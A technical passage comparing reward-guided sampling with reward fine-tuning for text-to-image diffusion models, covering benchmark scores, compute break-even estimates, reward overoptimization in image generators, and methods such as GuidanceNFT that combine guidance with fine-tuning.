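Jeon and Kim's comparison of guidance methods is the broadest recent one, but it has no fine-tuned baseline. They guided the four-step generator FLUX.2-klein-4B on 5,000 captions, first with PickScore and then with an aesthetic score. RadAG backpropagates the reward gradient only to a late attention block, NoiseTilt adds a noise-like version of the gradient to the random part of each step, and SVDD-PM selects among candidates without gradients. RadAG+ adds two refinements borrowed from classifier-free guidance.

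| Method | PickScore (target) | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score (target) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 22.89 | 1.071 | 0.296 | 5.29 | 1.071 |
| DPS | 23.03 | 1.087 | 0.297 | 5.34 | 1.073 |
| SVDD-PM | 23.39 | 1.138 | 0.302 | 5.57 | 1.079 |
| FreeDoM | 24.21 | 1.107 | 0.309 | 6.15 | 1.026 |
| NoiseTilt | 24.95 | 1.159 | 0.316 | 6.38 | 1.095 |
| RadAG | 25.29 | 1.195 | 0.321 | 6.52 | 1.107 |
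| RadAG+ | 25.83 | 1.216 | 0.326 | 6.73 | 1.099 |

The first three columns of scores come from guidance with PickScore and the last two from guidance with the aesthetic score. PickScore guidance raised both held-out rewards for every method. HPSv2 is the weaker check because it and PickScore are both fine-tuned from the same CLIP model, whereas ImageReward builds on a different network, BLIP. Aesthetic guidance improved ImageReward much less, and with FreeDoM it reduced the score from 1.071 to 1.026, and from 1.207 to 1.149 on the 9-billion-parameter version of the generator. The aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so its score doesn't reward a match between picture and text.

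Tuning probably accounts for some of the gaps. DPS raised PickScore by 0.14 points and FreeDoM by 1.31, although in this test FreeDoM differs from DPS only in repeating the third step. A difference in step size more likely explains the larger gain. Jeon and Kim write in one place that they kept the baselines' original settings and in another that they tuned the baselines on the same 100 captions as RadAG. They chose RadAG's settings to maximize the target reward, without considering the held-out rewards.

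The ranking also changes with the generator. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, FreeDoM reached a PickScore of 25.59 and RadAG 25.27. On SDXL, FreeDoM, NoiseTilt and DPS all beat RadAG, and DPS gained 2.26 points over no guidance. Part of that gain may come from the classifier-free guidance scale, which was 7.5 in the unguided runs on these two generators and 5 in the guided runs.

### When training pays for itself

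On FLUX.2-klein-4B, an RTX A6000 GPU takes 1.86 seconds per image with RadAG and 0.61 seconds without guidance. A fine-tuned model would save the difference, 1.25 seconds, on every image. Dividing the training time by this saving gives the number of images at which fine-tuning breaks even:

| Fine-tuning run | Training time | Images to break even |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT, Stable Diffusion 1.4, small run | 6 TPU-hours | 17,000 |
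| DRaFT, Stable Diffusion 1.4, large run | 128 TPU-hours | 368,000 |
| DRaFT-1 with stitched network, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 95 GPU-hours | 272,000 |
| DRaFT-1, FLUX.2-klein-4B (estimate) | 47 GPU-hours | 134,000 |

The first three rows mix hardware and generators, so they give only orders of magnitude. The last row estimates the compute time on the same GPU and model. In Jeon and Kim's timings, generating an image takes 0.52 seconds, and one decoding, one reward evaluation and the backward passes for one step take another 0.53 seconds. Clark and colleagues' large run used 160,000 images (10,000 updates of 16 images each), which would take about 47 hours at this rate. Their small run used 8,000 images and would break even after about 6,700 generated images. Both estimates assume that the new model needs as many training images as Stable Diffusion 1.4 did.

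The slower the guidance, the fewer images it takes before fine-tuning uses less total compute. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DPS takes 53 seconds per image, so generating roughly 9,000 images would take as much GPU time as 128 GPU-hours of DRaFT, if both figures refer to the same kind of GPU. The true break-even point is somewhat higher, because a fine-tuned model still needs time to generate each image.

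Guidance also takes compute upfront, to tune its settings. Jeon and Kim searched over four attention blocks, four perturbation strengths and four guidance scales for the smaller model. If they tried all 64 combinations on their 100 tuning captions, they generated 6,400 images per reward, which takes nearly four GPU-hours, more than the estimate for a small DRaFT run on the same GPU. Fine-tuning needs its own search for settings, so neither total is complete.

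### Reward hacking, variety and control

Fine-tuning can exploit a reward more thoroughly than guidance because its updates accumulate. Guidance on a four-step model adjusts each image four times and starts over for the next, while DRaFT's large run updates the same weights 10,000 times. When Clark and colleagues trained on an aesthetic score with 45 animal prompts, the images improved at first, but all the methods eventually produced nearly the same picture every time. Randomly switching off 95 percent of the reward network's units did not prevent this. Rewarding differences between images in a batch increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylized.

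Plug-in guidance also reduces variety, as the Gaussian examples showed, but different starting noise usually still leads to different images. Jeon and Kim's image comparison does not measure variety, so it cannot show how much RadAG or NoiseTilt preserves.

Training on finished images does not correct a poor reward. With CLIP as the reward, DRaFT raised the CLIP score for "a raccoon washing dishes", but the pictures deteriorated after many updates. Guidance with CLIP similarly harmed the images in the stitched-network experiments. Even with preference models as the reward, DRaFT sometimes produced elaborate images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

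DRaFT's gains carry over less well to a held-out reward than to new prompts. Training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.288, less than a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2. A model trained for HPSv2 on one collection of prompts scored 0.333 on another, compared with 0.347 for a model trained on prompts from the second collection. Guidance does not depend on generalizing to new prompts because it computes a gradient for each one.

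Guidance lets the user change the reward or its strength for each image. LoRA offers some of this flexibility after training. Multiplying its weight correction by a number between 0 and 1 moves the model smoothly between its original and fine-tuned behavior, and adding corrections trained on PickScore and HPSv2 mixes their styles. But a reward without a trained correction still needs a new training run, and the multiplier does not correspond to λ.

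Neither approach works through a service that only returns finished images. DRaFT and DPS need to backpropagate through the denoiser, and RadAG needs access to its attention layers. MPGD can treat the denoiser as a black box, but it still has to change the state between steps. A user who can only request images can generate several and keep the best. A company that owns the model can fine-tune it once and offer the fine-tuned model to all its users, without extra computation per image.

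### Combining the two

In theory, exact fine-tuning and exact guidance can be combined by adding their weighted rewards. If fine-tuning produces a distribution proportional to p(x_0) exp(λ_1 r_1(x_0)) and guidance then tilts it by exp(λ_2 r_2(x_0)), the target is the original distribution tilted by exp(λ_1 r_1(x_0) + λ_2 r_2(x_0)). A company could fine-tune a model on a general reward for good pictures, and a user could add a more specific reward during sampling.

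Fine-tuning first can also reduce the error of plug-in guidance, which grows with λ times the variance of the data. Suppose the running example calls for a total strength of λ = 2. The table compares guiding at full strength with fine-tuning exactly to λ = 1 and guiding the rest of the way, using the earlier formulas for the deterministic sampler:

| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact target, λ = 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
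| Plug-in guidance only, λ = 2 | 1.28 | 0.02 |
| Exact fine-tuning to λ = 1, then plug-in guidance, λ = 1 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

This works because the fine-tuned model in the example is still a correct denoiser for its own samples, which adjoint matching is designed to ensure. DRaFT changes the network to raise a reward, but its objective doesn't keep the output equal to the average clean image. Tweedie's formula may then fail, in which case guidance that relies on it would start from a wrong estimate.

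Experiments with classifier-free guidance show that adding guidance after fine-tuning can go badly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GuidanceNFT*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT, which trains without classifier-free guidance. They then sampled with and without this guidance:

| Training reward | Reward, no guidance | Guidance added afterwards | GuidanceNFT |
|---|---|---|---|
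| GenEval (requested objects) | 0.900 | 0.657 | 0.914 |
| Text rendering | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.975 |
| Several learned rewards | 1.519 | 1.495 | 1.528 |

Adding guidance afterwards lowered all three rewards. This may be because fine-tuning had changed the network's unconditional prediction, which classifier-free guidance subtracts. But in a separate ImageNet experiment, restoring the original unconditional prediction recovered only a little of the lost reward.

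Training on guided samples without further changes also failed, and Liu and colleagues traced the problem to DiffusionNFT's loss. The method adds noise to generated images and compares the average velocity of high-reward images, v⁺, with that of low-reward ones, v⁻. It then moves the model along v⁺ − v⁻. The loss needs a reference velocity equal to

a v⁺ + (1 − a) v⁻,

where a is the average reward at that noisy state, on a scale from 0 to 1. DiffusionNFT uses the model's own prediction as the reference. With guided samples this prediction is wrong by some error e, and the update gains an unwanted term (1 − 2a)e. In a two-dimensional example, this term was 2.4 times as large as the intended update in the first round.

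GuidanceNFT trains a second network on the guided samples to supply the right reference. The resulting model still samples with classifier-free guidance, but its training accounts for it. GuidanceNFT also preserved more of the model's ability to draw the requested objects. After training on text rendering, it scored 0.488 on GenEval, while DiffusionNFT without guidance scored 0.035. The original model with guidance scored 0.636, so GuidanceNFT still lost some of that ability.

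A model can also learn to reproduce guided sampling in a single pass. Liu and colleagues describe Model Guidance, an earlier method that does this for classifier-free guidance. It trains the conditional prediction M_c toward

v + κ(M_c − M_∅),

where v is the ordinary training target, M_∅ is the unconditional prediction and κ is a number between 0 and 1. If C is the average of v, training settles where M_c = C + κ(M_c − M_∅). Solving for M_c gives classifier-free guidance with scale 1/(1 − κ), so κ = 0.75 corresponds to a scale of 4. The model then needs one evaluation per step instead of two.

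The same approach could train a network to output the noise prediction that reward guidance would have produced. Sampling would no longer need the reward model or its gradients, but the network would also learn the errors of the plug-in estimate.

In *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (2025) leave the denoiser unchanged and train only a small network that chooses the scale of classifier-free guidance for each caption and noise level. One part of the loss rewards a high CLIP score for the guided clean-image estimate. Because this alone could lead to reward hacking, a second part adds noise to real images, partly removes it with guidance, and penalizes results that differ from real images with the same amount of noise. They report that training with both parts improves FID and the match between images and captions. The network can change only how far each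 step moves along the classifier-free guidance direction, so it is less able than DRaFT to exploit the reward, but also less able to satisfy a reward that has little to do with the caption.
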